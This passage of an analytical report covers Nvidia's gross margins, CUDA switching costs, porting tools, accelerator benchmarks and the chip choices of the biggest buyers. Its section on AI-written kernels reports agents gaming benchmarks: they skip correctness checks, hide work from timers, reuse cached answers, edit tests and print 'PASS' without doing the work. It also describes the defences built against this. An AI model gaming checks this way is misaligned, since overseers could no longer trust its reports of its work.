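Memory makers show more clearly how a shortage can affect margins. Their chips follow shared, published standards, and programmers don't write software for one company's memory. Micron's gross margin was −9% in fiscal 2023, when there was a glut of chips. It was 40% in fiscal 2025 and about 74% in the quarter that ended in February 2026, almost the same as Nvidia's. Micron forecast about 81% for the following quarter. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of the fast memory in AI accelerators, had an operating margin of about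 72% in early 2026, higher than Nvidia's 67% in October.

A shortage can therefore produce a margin as high as Nvidia's without any contribution from software. If Micron's cost per chip stayed the same, its prices must have risen about 2.3-fold to take its margin from 40% to 74%. Memory makers own their factories and pay for them whether or not they are busy, so most of any price increase becomes profit. Nvidia pays suppliers for each chip, so this effect is weaker for it.

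Memory is an imperfect comparison because its customers can't switch suppliers quickly either. Three companies make nearly all of the memory used in accelerators, and Nvidia tests each supplier's product for months before using it. But this was also true when Micron was losing money on every sale, so the change in its margins since then came from demand and supply.

Nvidia's high margins have lasted longer than those of memory makers. Micron's margin went from −9% to 74% in about two and a half years, and memory makers' profits have collapsed after every earlier boom. Nvidia's quarterly margin has stayed above 70% since the middle of 2023, apart from the quarter that ended in April 2025, when it reported an adjusted margin of 61.0%, or 71.3% without the charge for its China chips. This stability suggests an advantage that lasts longer than a shortage, such as better systems or the cost of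 switching to another supplier. The evidence would be stronger if accelerators had not been scarce for most of those three years, because Nvidia has not yet gone through a slump like the one that wiped out Micron's margin.

### What a chip costs to make

Nvidia doesn't publish the cost of individual chips, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the silicon, the price of a wafer, the share of chips that work, and the prices of memory and packaging. Before the steepest rise in memory prices, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a B200, one of the main Blackwell GPUs, cost about $6,400 to make, with a plausible range of $5,700 to $7,300. Memory made up nearly half of that. When Nvidia introduced Blackwell, Huang said such a chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

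At $35,000, the margin on the chip would be 82%. The company's overall margin is lower, partly because it also supplies circuit boards, cooling, switches and CPUs, and partly because it pays for testing, shipping and repairs. Huang gave his price range in a television interview, and large buyers negotiate.

These estimates put the margin at about $28,600 per chip, but they can't show whether buyers paid it out of desperation or for better software. Comparing the chip's price with a rival's is more useful. In early 2024, Citi analysts estimated that AMD was charging Microsoft about $10,000 for its MI300X and other customers $15,000 or more. An H100 cost at least $25,000 at the time.

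| | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate price in early 2024 | $25,000 or more | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 990 | 1,307 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 5.3 |

AMD's chip was better on every listed specification, and its extra memory probably made it more expensive to produce. Buyers still paid much more for Nvidia's. Hardware specifications can't explain that, so software, networking, reliability, supply or the cost of switching must be part of the reason.

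In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the results of five months of tests of these chips. The H100 trained models faster than the MI300X running AMD's public software, and SemiAnalysis blamed bugs and poorly tuned kernels in that software. A new customer with no CUDA code would have had the same trouble, so at least some of the price difference paid for software that made the H100 perform better.

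The price formula for staying or leaving gives a rough idea of how much better Nvidia's product would have to be. Suppose an H100 costs $25,000, an MI300X costs $15,000, and each costs $10,000 to run. A customer with no switching costs would be indifferent between them if the H100 did 1.4 times as much work. Their arithmetic specifications suggest that it should do only three-quarters as much. Software and networking would therefore have had to raise Nvidia's relative output by about 85% for quality alone to justify the price. That is a large improvement but not an absurd one, since FlashAttention-3 made one important operation up to twice as fast on the H100 without any change to the chip. If the real improvement was smaller, then availability, switching costs or doubts about AMD's future products accounted for the rest of the price difference.

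The comparison is two generations old. AMD has since improved its software, and its latest chips come in complete racks like Nvidia's. But the comparison is still the clearest case of a chip with better hardware selling for a lower price.

### The rise in memory prices

The 2026 memory shortage made Nvidia a buyer of scarce goods as well as a seller. On its August earnings call, Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 74% for the October quarter, 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, and 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. Management attributed the fall to memory prices that kept rising faster than expected, and the later recovery to Nvidia's own price increases and newer products with higher margins. The October quarter's margin was 74.8%, above the forecast, but Nvidia did not raise its forecast for the next quarter.

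Gross margin can fall as a percentage even if Nvidia passes higher costs on to its customers. Suppose Nvidia sells a system for $100 that costs $25.20 to make, which matches its October margin. The table shows three ways the margin could fall to 71.5%.

| New price | New cost | Rise in cost | Gross profit per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | $28.50 | 13% | $71.50 |
| $104.60 | $29.80 | 18% | $74.80 |
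| $115.00 | $32.80 | 30% | $82.20 |

In the middle row, Nvidia passes on all of the extra cost and earns the same as before, but its margin falls by more than three percentage points. In the bottom row, it earns 10% more on each system than before the shortage. To keep its margin constant, it would have to raise its price by about four dollars for every extra dollar of cost.

The bottom row may be plausible. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have been notified of price rises of more than 15% on some AI servers because of memory costs. Server makers also buy memory and other parts, so Nvidia's own prices may have risen by more or less than that. Nobody outside Nvidia knows which row is most accurate.

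The timing of Nvidia's price quotes can explain the delay between the higher costs and the higher margin. Huang has said that the company's quoted prices are final. If it quoted prices for January deliveries before memory became so expensive, it has to absorb the difference until new orders replace the old ones. Its forecast for fiscal 2028 requires only a modest price increase. At unchanged costs, raising the gross margin from 71.5% to 72.5% takes a price increase of about 3.6%, while returning to 75% would take 14%.

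A new product could also be responsible for part of the dip, because early production of a complicated system tends to be expensive and Vera Rubin is now at that stage. Nvidia's adjusted margin was 75.0% in the quarter that ended in October 2024, before Blackwell racks went into full production. It fell to 71.3% by April 2025, excluding the China charge, and recovered to 73.6% by October 2025, according to NVIDIA's figures. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that it was back at 75% by the middle of 2026.

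Even if Nvidia had passed on the whole increase in memory prices, that would be weak evidence about CUDA's effect on its margin. Every accelerator maker needs the same memory, so the increase also raises rivals' costs, and Nvidia's customers can't avoid it by switching. Companies in a perfectly competitive market would pass on such an increase in full. 凤凰网 reports that AMD expects its adjusted margin to slip from 56% to about 55% in the last quarter of 2026, although its product mix is also changing.

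A cost that fell on Nvidia alone would be much more informative. If Nvidia raised its prices by the full amount and lost no orders to AMD or Google, its customers must have valued its chips at well above their price or faced high switching costs. The memory shortage can't provide that test, but it does show that Nvidia's suppliers also have market power. When memory is scarce enough, part of what AI companies are willing to pay for computing goes to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and CUDA gives Nvidia no obvious way to prevent it.

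### Whether the accounting inquiry affects the figures

All of these comparisons rely on Nvidia's accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating the company's accounting, according to press reports collected in The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is unclear, and it could end without charges.

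On 4 December 2026 Nvidia announced that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report for the first time in twenty years. It admitted a "material weakness" in its financial controls, meaning that they might fail to catch a significant error. It also withdrew its earlier conclusion that those controls were effective, along with its auditor's report on them. Nvidia maintains that the weakness caused no misstatement in its published accounts, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The figures for the October quarter come from its earnings announcement of 17 November, so they are more provisional than the other figures.

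The known questions are unlikely to change the gross margin much. Some concern how Nvidia divides its sales among countries, which affects neither total revenue nor total cost. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that Nvidia is also re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan and how it accounted for them. If Nvidia had to reverse those sales, it would remove both their revenue and their costs, so the margin would barely move unless those sales were unusually profitable.

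Loan guarantees are more relevant. Nvidia has backed loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips, and Kress reportedly questioned how the company selected the borrowers and valued the guarantees (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*). If a start-up pays $35,000 per chip and the guarantee is worth $2,000 per chip to it, the real price is about $33,000. If Nvidia had to deduct 5% of its October revenue for this kind of support, a hypothetical and rather large figure, its gross margin would fall from 74.8% to 73.5%. That would not close the gap with AMD or undo the rise since 2022.

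The guarantees matter more for how to interpret the shortage. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School quoted by Estrada, points out that they make it harder to judge how much demand would exist without Nvidia's help. If Nvidia finances part of the demand that makes its chips scarce, part of the scarcity rent depends on its willingness to take risks.

### A range for software's contribution

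Nvidia's gross margin can't be divided neatly among its causes, because one can take over when another disappears. While rivals are sold out, the cost of leaving CUDA doesn't affect what a buyer will pay, but it matters again once rivals have chips to sell. Lock-in may therefore contribute little to today's margin and still support prices after the shortage ends.

With that caution, rough limits on software's share of Nvidia's price are 10% and 30%. The upper limit is generous. At AMD's margin, Nvidia's prices would be 43% lower, but software can't explain that whole difference, because Nvidia also has better connections between chips, better terms from suppliers and a rival that has to offer discounts. The lower limit assumes a modest software advantage. If good kernels and libraries let a chip do 10% more work than a rival with equal circuits, a buyer who would otherwise spend $30,000 on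 buying and running the rival chip will pay about $3,000 more, or roughly a tenth of the price.

| Share of Nvidia's price due to software | Gross margin without it | Points of margin explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.0% | 3 |
| 20% | 68.5% | 6 |
| 30% | 64.0% | 11 |

Software thus probably explains 3 to 11 points of the roughly 75% margin. This is a judgement from indirect evidence, and it covers both software that makes the chip better and software that makes it harder to switch away from. The effect on profit is much larger than the effect on the margin. At October's sales volume, 10% to 30% of the price comes to $12 billion to $35 billion a quarter, compared with operating income of $77.5 billion.

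The quality of the whole system, including what software contributes, looks like the largest cause. This fits both Nvidia's high data-centre margins before the shortage and AMD's low margin while selling into the same shortage. Scarcity probably comes second, but it could come first if AMD is still delivering chips at prices agreed long ago, because its margin would then understate what buyers would pay today. Lock-in is likely to be the smallest of the three for Nvidia as a whole, because hyperscalers supply about half of its revenue and can spread the cost of switching over huge orders. For a small customer with years of its own CUDA code, the order could be reversed.

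Better data could settle much of this, because the three causes predict different prices.

| Observation | If lock-in sets the price | If quality sets it | If scarcity sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CUDA user and a newcomer place the same order | The CUDA user pays more | Both pay the same | Both pay the same |
| A customer finishes moving its programs to a second supplier | Its price from Nvidia falls | No change | No change |
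| Rivals have plenty of unsold chips | The price holds for CUDA users | The price holds while Nvidia's chips do more work | The price falls for everyone |

To use the table, a researcher would need the prices in individual contracts, along with each customer's size, its dependence on CUDA and the delivery dates that competing suppliers offered. The researcher would also need measurements of rival chips running the customer's own programs, since a newcomer and a CUDA user may have different workloads. Gross margins for each product would show whether Nvidia earns its premium on GPUs, networking equipment or complete racks. Nvidia and its largest customers hold most of this information, and competition authorities can demand it.

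## Tools that let programs run on other chips

A company that wants to leave CUDA can convert its source code, run its CUDA programs through a translator or a different compiler, write kernels in a language that works on several chips, or use ready-made serving software that supports several. All four options reduce *S*, the one-time cost of leaving. But if a program runs slowly on the rival's chips, θ is high, and the company will still pay a lot for Nvidia's.

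A program that runs on a new chip may still give wrong results or run slowly. For example, a kernel written for Nvidia's groups of 32 threads can add up a group's numbers in five rounds of halving. On an AMD chip with groups of 64, the same kernel can leave half of the numbers out of the total without producing an error message. Even after an engineer corrects that, the kernel may be slow because its tiles are the wrong size for the chip.

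### Converting CUDA source code

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Programmers write kernels for it in HIP, a version of C++ that AMD designed to be almost identical to CUDA C++. AMD's conversion tool, HIPIFY, replaces the CUDA names in a program with their AMD equivalents. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`, and calls to cuBLAS become calls to AMD's equivalent library. An engineer then compiles the result, fixes whatever the tool couldn't convert, checks the output against that of the original program, and retunes the slow kernels.

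Swapping the names takes little time. AMD reported in 2016 that 99.6% of the roughly 55,000 lines of code in Caffe, an early deep learning framework, needed no change or converted automatically, and that one developer finished the rest in less than a week. PyTorch's developers run the conversion every time they build the AMD version, so they maintain only one set of source files.

HIPIFY can't convert PTX instructions written into a kernel, or find an AMD equivalent for every Nvidia hardware feature. The fastest kernels use these instructions and features most, so the code HIPIFY can't convert can be a tiny share of a program but account for much of its running time. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* warns that HIPIFY isn't a guaranteed solution, especially for programs that need top speed. A company that also keeps its Nvidia version has to update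 the AMD copy whenever the original changes, unless it automates the conversion as PyTorch does.

AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, should make it easier to convert programs written for Nvidia's chips. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the chip runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, and has a data-copying unit almost identical to the one Nvidia introduced with Hopper. But the MI455X's instruction set is completely different from that of its predecessor, the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and retest its own best kernels. Nvidia has less of this work to do, because Rubin's instructions are very similar to Blackwell's.

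### Running CUDA programs without converting them

When a compiled CUDA program starts under ZLUDA, it loads ZLUDA's files in place of Nvidia's. ZLUDA translates the program's PTX into machine code for an AMD GPU and replaces each call to the CUDA driver or libraries with an equivalent call to AMD's software.

To run CUDA programs on other chips, ZLUDA has to copy the behaviour of a very large system, including the calls that Nvidia's components make to one another. For example, cuBLAS relies on a second library, cuBLASLt, and cuDNN calls the driver directly, as Tom's Hardware explains. In mid-2025, ZLUDA (2025) reported that it could get through 552 of the more than 8,000 CUDA calls made by llm.c, a compact program that trains GPT-2. It had previously failed at the first call. Its developers were also still working to match its arithmetic to Nvidia's to the last bit.

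ZLUDA has also had trouble keeping a sponsor. AMD paid for its development for two years and then stopped. The developer, Andrzej Janik, published the code in 2024 but had to withdraw it and start rewriting after AMD objected. A new backer paid for two full-time developers in 2025, but that funding had ended by the release of version 6 in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that ZLUDA was again Janik's hobby. The *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026), from the makers of a competing tool, says ZLUDA doesn't support AMD's data-centre GPUs, which are the ones that matter for Nvidia's margin.

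That competing tool, SCALE, needs a program's source code but doesn't require changes to it. Spectral Compute, a London company that four engineers founded in 2018, according to TechSpot, designed it as a replacement for nvcc that turns the same CUDA files into a program for AMD's GPUs. The company's 2025 paper *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* calls the main obstacle a "CUDA dialect problem". CUDA has no formal specification, so programmers treat whatever nvcc accepts as correct, and other compilers reject some of it. SCALE therefore has a mode that imitates nvcc, and its own versions of CUDA's runtime and driver functions.

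In May 2026 Spectral Compute published speed tests of its SCALE compiler on Rodinia, an older collection of mostly scientific programs. On AMD's MI300X with ROCm 7.2, programs compiled with SCALE beat the HIP versions in 10 of 14 cases and were 6.2 times as fast on average. One ran 33.8 times as fast, probably more because its HIP version was badly tuned than because of SCALE. On Nvidia's B300 with CUDA 13, programs compiled with SCALE averaged 98% of the speed of those compiled with nvcc. The tests show that SCALE is a good compiler, but they don't compare an AMD chip with an Nvidia one. Rodinia contains no large language models, so the results don't show how much speed a company's AI kernels would lose if it moved them this way.

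### Writing kernels in a portable language

Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI, lets programmers write kernels in a form of Python. The programmer describes operations on whole tiles of a matrix, and the compiler decides which threads handle which numbers, when to copy a tile into the fast memory beside the cores, and which matrix instruction to use. Triton has compilers for Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, so one source file can produce kernels for all three.

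Most PyTorch users get Triton kernels without writing any. When a developer adds `torch.compile` to a program, PyTorch records the model's operations as a graph and looks for adjacent operations it can merge. For example, it might combine a multiplication, an addition and a rounding step into one kernel, which avoids writing the intermediate results to main memory and reading them back. PyTorch then generates Triton code for the merged kernel, and Triton compiles it for whichever GPU is present.

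Code from a compiler that supports many chips is rarely as fast as code an expert writes for one. In 2024, engineers from PyTorch and IBM replaced all the CUDA kernels in Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with Triton ones. The model slowed down even on Nvidia's own chips, generating text at 76% to 78% of its original speed on an H100 and 62% to 82% on an A100. Triton has improved since then. On other chips, programmers often have to choose new tile sizes and may have to reorganise kernels designed for Nvidia's memory.

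Nvidia's CUDA Tile uses the same style of programming. The programmer writes tile operations in Python, and Nvidia's software translates them into Tile IR, an intermediate code with the same role as PTX for ordinary kernels. Nvidia has published Tile IR's specification, so a rival could in principle write its own compiler for it. But Nvidia's own compiler, which turns Tile IR into fast machine code, is still proprietary and supports only Nvidia's GPUs.

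CUDA Tile competes with Triton. A developer who chooses CUDA Tile may get earlier access to Nvidia's new circuits but gives up Triton's support for AMD. But tile code contains fewer assumptions about a particular chip than CUDA C++ does, so a rival should find it easier to build a conversion tool for it.

### PyTorch on Google's TPUs

Google supports PyTorch through XLA, a compiler that processes a large part of a model at once and plans its calculations and communication together. Google built XLA for its own frameworks, the most important of which is now JAX, and then spent years trying to connect PyTorch to it. The first attempt, PyTorch/XLA, collected operations to compile later and required every chip to run the same program. The second, TorchAX, translated PyTorch's operations into JAX's.

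The third, TorchTPU, makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device by filling in a column of PyTorch's dispatcher. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) write in *TorchTPU* that Google designed it so that a developer could change the device name in an existing script to "tpu" without changing the program's core. PyTorch can then send operations to the TPU one at a time, which helps with debugging, or TorchTPU can merge them as they arrive. Google reports that merging makes programs at least 50% faster and sometimes more than twice as fast. For the highest speed, developers use `torch.compile`, which on TPUs passes the graph to XLA instead of generating Triton code.

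Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open-source software on 20 October 2026 (Simpson, *Introducing TorchTPU*, 2026). Amazon opened a public test version of TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch to Amazon's Trainium chips, at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

A PyTorch model can run correctly on a TPU and still waste much of the chip's computing capacity. Many models use attention vectors of length 64, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at lengths of 128 or 256. Changing the length requires changing the model and retraining it. In April 2026, Google was still trying to stop the XLA compiler from recompiling programs whenever the length of the text changed. Engineers who need custom kernels have to write them in Pallas, Google's kernel language, or in JAX.

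SemiAnalysis published the first outside measurements of the new software in September, while the software was still in private testing. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on Google's Ironwood TPU and two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. All three chips used 8-bit numbers and handled requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis estimated the costs for a large company that buys the chips.

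| | Google Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that slower setting | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

At the slower setting, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens per chip than the B200 but 50% more per dollar. These figures imply that a B200 costs about 43% more per hour, so most of Ironwood's advantage per dollar came from its lower price. The software kept θ close to one, so the lower hourly price led to a lower cost per token.

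The comparison favours Google in some respects. Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimise, and the work took hundreds of engineering hours. Nvidia's GPUs were still ahead when they used 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't calculate with directly. Ibarra and colleagues also found that a GB300 rack delivered about 30% more per dollar at medium response times, using serving methods that Google hadn't yet optimised for outside customers.

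The hours give a rough idea of what it costs to move one model. Even 1,000 hours at $300 an hour would cost $300,000, far less than the $20 million in the earlier switching example. But these engineers started with a compiler and kernels that Google had been developing for a decade, and each new type of model may need more work.

### Serving software that runs on several chips

Companies that run existing models can avoid much of this work by using vLLM or SGLang, which are open-source server programs. Like TensorRT-LLM, they store the intermediate results of each conversation so that the chip needn't calculate them again. A company's other programs send them requests over a standard web interface, so moving to AMD can mean installing another version of the server and changing nothing else. However, someone must already have written and tested fast kernels for that model on the AMD chip.

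SemiAnalysis has measured how well this works. In *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (2025), Chen, Patel and colleagues spent six months testing the belief that AMD's servers were cheaper to run and found that it depended on the task. That October, the firm began continuous public tests with *InferenceMAX* (2025), by Chen, Patel and Nishball. Their main measure is the cost per token at a given speed for each user, because a chip can produce more tokens in total if each user gets them more slowly.

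By February 2026, AMD's MI355X was roughly level with Nvidia's B200 in one important test. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran DeepSeek R1 in SGLang with 8-bit numbers on each type of chip, using one group of chips to read requests and another of the same type to generate answers. With 4-bit numbers, the MI355X fell well behind. In one test, it could barely beat the B200 even when it alone used a technique that predicts several tokens at a time.

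Patel and colleagues blamed poor composability. AMD's optimisations worked separately but not well together, and large AI laboratories use them together. Three optimisations that an operator can each switch on or off give eight combinations, and each model and chip may need its own fixes. At that time, none of vLLM's automatic tests ran on the MI355X, so a change that broke the AMD version could go unnoticed until customers installed it. AMD added tests for eight major groups of features in June, but Shan and colleagues report that it still hadn't shown test coverage equal to Nvidia's.

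In August SemiAnalysis switched from artificial requests to recordings of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. The requests were long and reused most of their earlier text, so the software for storing and moving intermediate results mattered more. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that results varied widely between models.

| Model | Software on AMD's MI355X | Nvidia system and software | Result |
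|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang | SGLang | Nvidia more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang | SGLang | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM, AMD's own engine | GB300 rack with SGLang or TensorRT-LLM | AMD cheaper over part of the range |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM | GB300 rack with vLLM | AMD cheaper at response times of 40 to 60 seconds |
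| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang | B200 with vLLM | Level until 21 August, then Nvidia cheaper |

A twentyfold difference can't come from the chips, because their specifications differ by far less. AMD's results on GLM 5.3 also depended heavily on which software it used. The ATOM results show what the MI355X can do after tuning by AMD's own engineers. But ATOM lacks features that many companies need, and Quilici and colleagues know of only one small business unit that uses it in production. The SGLang and vLLM results are therefore closer to what a customer would get.

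Nvidia's chips also perform poorly when the software for them isn't ready. B200 servers initially ran Kimi K3 much worse than AMD's servers did, because vLLM couldn't combine two features that the B200 needed for a model of that size. Hopper GPUs struggled with Kimi K3 as well, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes partly to a lack of kernels for those older chips.

The results also depend on the test settings. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* criticizes Nvidia's published comparison for using 4-bit numbers and aggressive prediction of several tokens at a time. AMD reports that with 8-bit numbers and no such prediction, the MI355X was cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 when serving many users at once. That result is useful to a company that needs 8-bit accuracy, but a laboratory that uses 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction can learn little from it about its own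 costs.

SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 chip at $2.31 an hour and an MI355X at $1.50, so Nvidia's chip must generate 54% more tokens per hour to match the MI355X's cost per token. In that test, the GB300 was 11% cheaper per token, which means it generated about 1.7 times as many tokens per hour. At 200 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the MI355X as unable to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, even with short requests. A discount would not solve this, because buying more chips would let an operator serve more users but would not give any of them answers that fast.

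Fast software can also give wrong answers, which tests of speed alone would miss. Before March 2026, DeepSeek R1 scored almost zero on a set of school mathematics problems when it ran on AMD's chips with one optimisation for serving many users, and above 95% without it. Another fault, which AMD fixed in June, came from a kernel that used memory without clearing it first. The model still wrote fluent text, but its answers were wrong. In July, Shan and colleagues reported a third fault, which AMD had declined to prioritise. With 64 requests running at once, the score dropped from about 94% to 80%.

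### AI-written kernels

If AI can write and tune kernels, Nvidia's rivals need fewer of the specialists it has spent two decades recruiting. In early 2025, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues at Stanford University introduced KernelBench, which tests whether language models can write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch programs. The best models of the time produced a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. Also in early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outsiders found that some of the speedups were false, and Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the test to avoid the correctness check.

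Today's models are much better, but measuring their kernels is still difficult. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) repeated the original test with seven newer models on an Nvidia H200 and corrected two weaknesses. One was that the baseline used PyTorch's default setting, which multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision. Changing that setting lets PyTorch use Tensor Cores with slightly rounded numbers, which raises the H200's peak speed from 67 to about 495 trillion operations per second. An AI-written kernel that beat the default might only have matched what a developer could get by changing one line of code.

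The other weakness was the test data. A kernel that assumes every input is positive gives correct results until it receives a negative number, so *KernelBench-Verified* used four kinds of input that the models hadn't seen. It also found that 28% of the best model's kernels had higher peak memory use than the code they replaced. If a server is already short of memory, such a kernel could reduce the number of users the server can handle, even if it runs faster.

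AI agents have also found ways to make kernels appear faster than they are. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that moved work to a background thread or to a queue that the timer didn't cover. Others saved the answer from one run and returned it in the next. In response, the benchmark changes the inputs, clears the GPU's cache before each timed run, and uses another AI model to inspect the code. It also compares each kernel's speed with the hardware's theoretical limit, which exposes some false results because no real kernel can exceed that limit.

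AMD's engineers have had the same problems. Their kernel-writing agent, GEAK, works inside a larger system that finds the slowest kernels in a server, has agents rewrite them, and tests whether the whole server gets faster. The engineers had to stop agents from editing the tests, printing "PASS" without doing the work, and calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. Shan and colleagues report that, with these protections, one rewritten kernel made a complete serving program on the MI355X 21.8% faster. Attempts to improve another important type of kernel stalled at about 10%.

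Agents also help with the routine parts of porting. SemiAnalysis uses them to install new models on AMD's and Nvidia's chips, read the error messages and repair the serving software. Shan and colleagues say that a team of "2.5 engineers" could not have worked so quickly a few months earlier. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's own serving software running on AMD hardware. That is quick for software that thousands of companies depend on, but getting a program to run is the easiest stage of porting, and Anthropic hasn't published how fast the software ran on AMD's chips.

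### Whether cheaper programming weakens Nvidia

Better porting tools lower *S* for any company that has its source code, but how much they lower its price limit depends on how many chips it buys. In the earlier example, the switching cost was $20 million, and a buyer of 1,000 chips would pay up to $46,000 for each. If AI cut that cost to $2 million, the limit would fall to $28,000. For the buyer of 200,000 chips, it would fall by only $90, from $26,100 to $26,010. Small buyers with a lot of CUDA code therefore have the most to gain, provided they can test the new version properly. For a bank or hospital, checking the results may cost more than producing the new code.

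The effect on θ is less clear, because Nvidia can use the same agents. If they make both companies' kernels 20% faster, θ and the most a newcomer will pay for Nvidia's chip stay the same. If they help most where the existing software is worst, θ falls. Suppose two chips have the same peak speed, but Nvidia's kernels reach 75% of it and the rival's reach 50%. θ is then 1.5, and with the earlier prices a newcomer would pay up to $35,000 for Nvidia's chip. If agents closed half of the gap to the peak on both chips, Nvidia's kernels would reach 87.5% and the rival's 75%. θ would fall to about 1.17, and the newcomer's limit would fall to $25,000.

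AMD has far more room for improvement than Nvidia on several popular models, and agents can read and change most of AMD's kernels and its compiler because they are open source. But Nvidia's chips also have room for improvement in some uses. TileRT, an open-source engine developed outside Nvidia, merges all the steps of generating a token into one continuously running kernel. On one B200 server, it gave each user up to 500 tokens per second on GLM-5, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running ordinary serving software, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The August change in the DeepSeek results also came from new software for Nvidia's chips.

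Agents need chips to test their work on, and Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's engineers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have for software development. Each engineer can now run dozens of agents, so the shortage holds AMD back more than it did when people wrote all the kernels. AMD can fix the shortage by selling slightly fewer of the chips it makes.

So far, the evidence is stronger for a lower *S* than for a lower θ. Small teams now get new models running on AMD's chips in days, and PyTorch programs need fewer changes to run on TPUs. But whether the result is competitive still depends heavily on the model, the serving software and even the week of the test. A company that runs one or two stable models can tune them and benefit from a cheaper chip. A company that must offer every new model on release day has a stronger reason to stay with Nvidia,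 even if moving its code costs almost nothing.

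## What the largest chip buyers have done

The largest buyers should be the first to use alternatives to Nvidia's chips, because they can spread the cost of leaving CUDA over more chips. Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all use alternatives or have signed contracts to use them. They have also kept buying from Nvidia, whose sales to hyperscalers doubled in the year to July 2026. Lock-in is too weak to stop these companies from using other chips, so something else must explain most of what they still spend with Nvidia.

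Companies usually give the size of these deals in gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power the equipment draws. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives figures for one planned site that work out to about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015, and it trains and runs its Gemini models on them. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. It buys these chips from Broadcom and other suppliers, so Nvidia earns no margin on them.

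Google built its own compilers and frameworks years before Gemini, so it never had to move Gemini off CUDA. Its example shows that a company with enough computing work to justify its own chips can avoid lock-in from the start, but it offers little evidence of what leaving would cost a company with years of CUDA code.

Amazon introduced Trainium in 2020. By October 2025 it had almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in Project Rainier, a group of data centres that it built for Anthropic. Amazon advertises Trainium2 as giving 30% to 40% more performance per dollar than its GPU servers, but it trained its own Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia chips, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, CIO Dive reported.

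Both companies also buy Nvidia's GPUs to rent to cloud customers, who choose which chips they use. OpenAI's first large contract with Amazon's cloud, signed in November 2025 and worth $38 billion, was for Nvidia GPUs, although Amazon would have preferred to fill its data centres with its own Trainium chips.

### Anthropic's three chip families

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity, mostly on Trainium. It also reached a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027.

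These are mostly promises of future capacity. Epoch AI (2026) still attributed all TPUs to Google in its data for 2025, but noted that Broadcom planned to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

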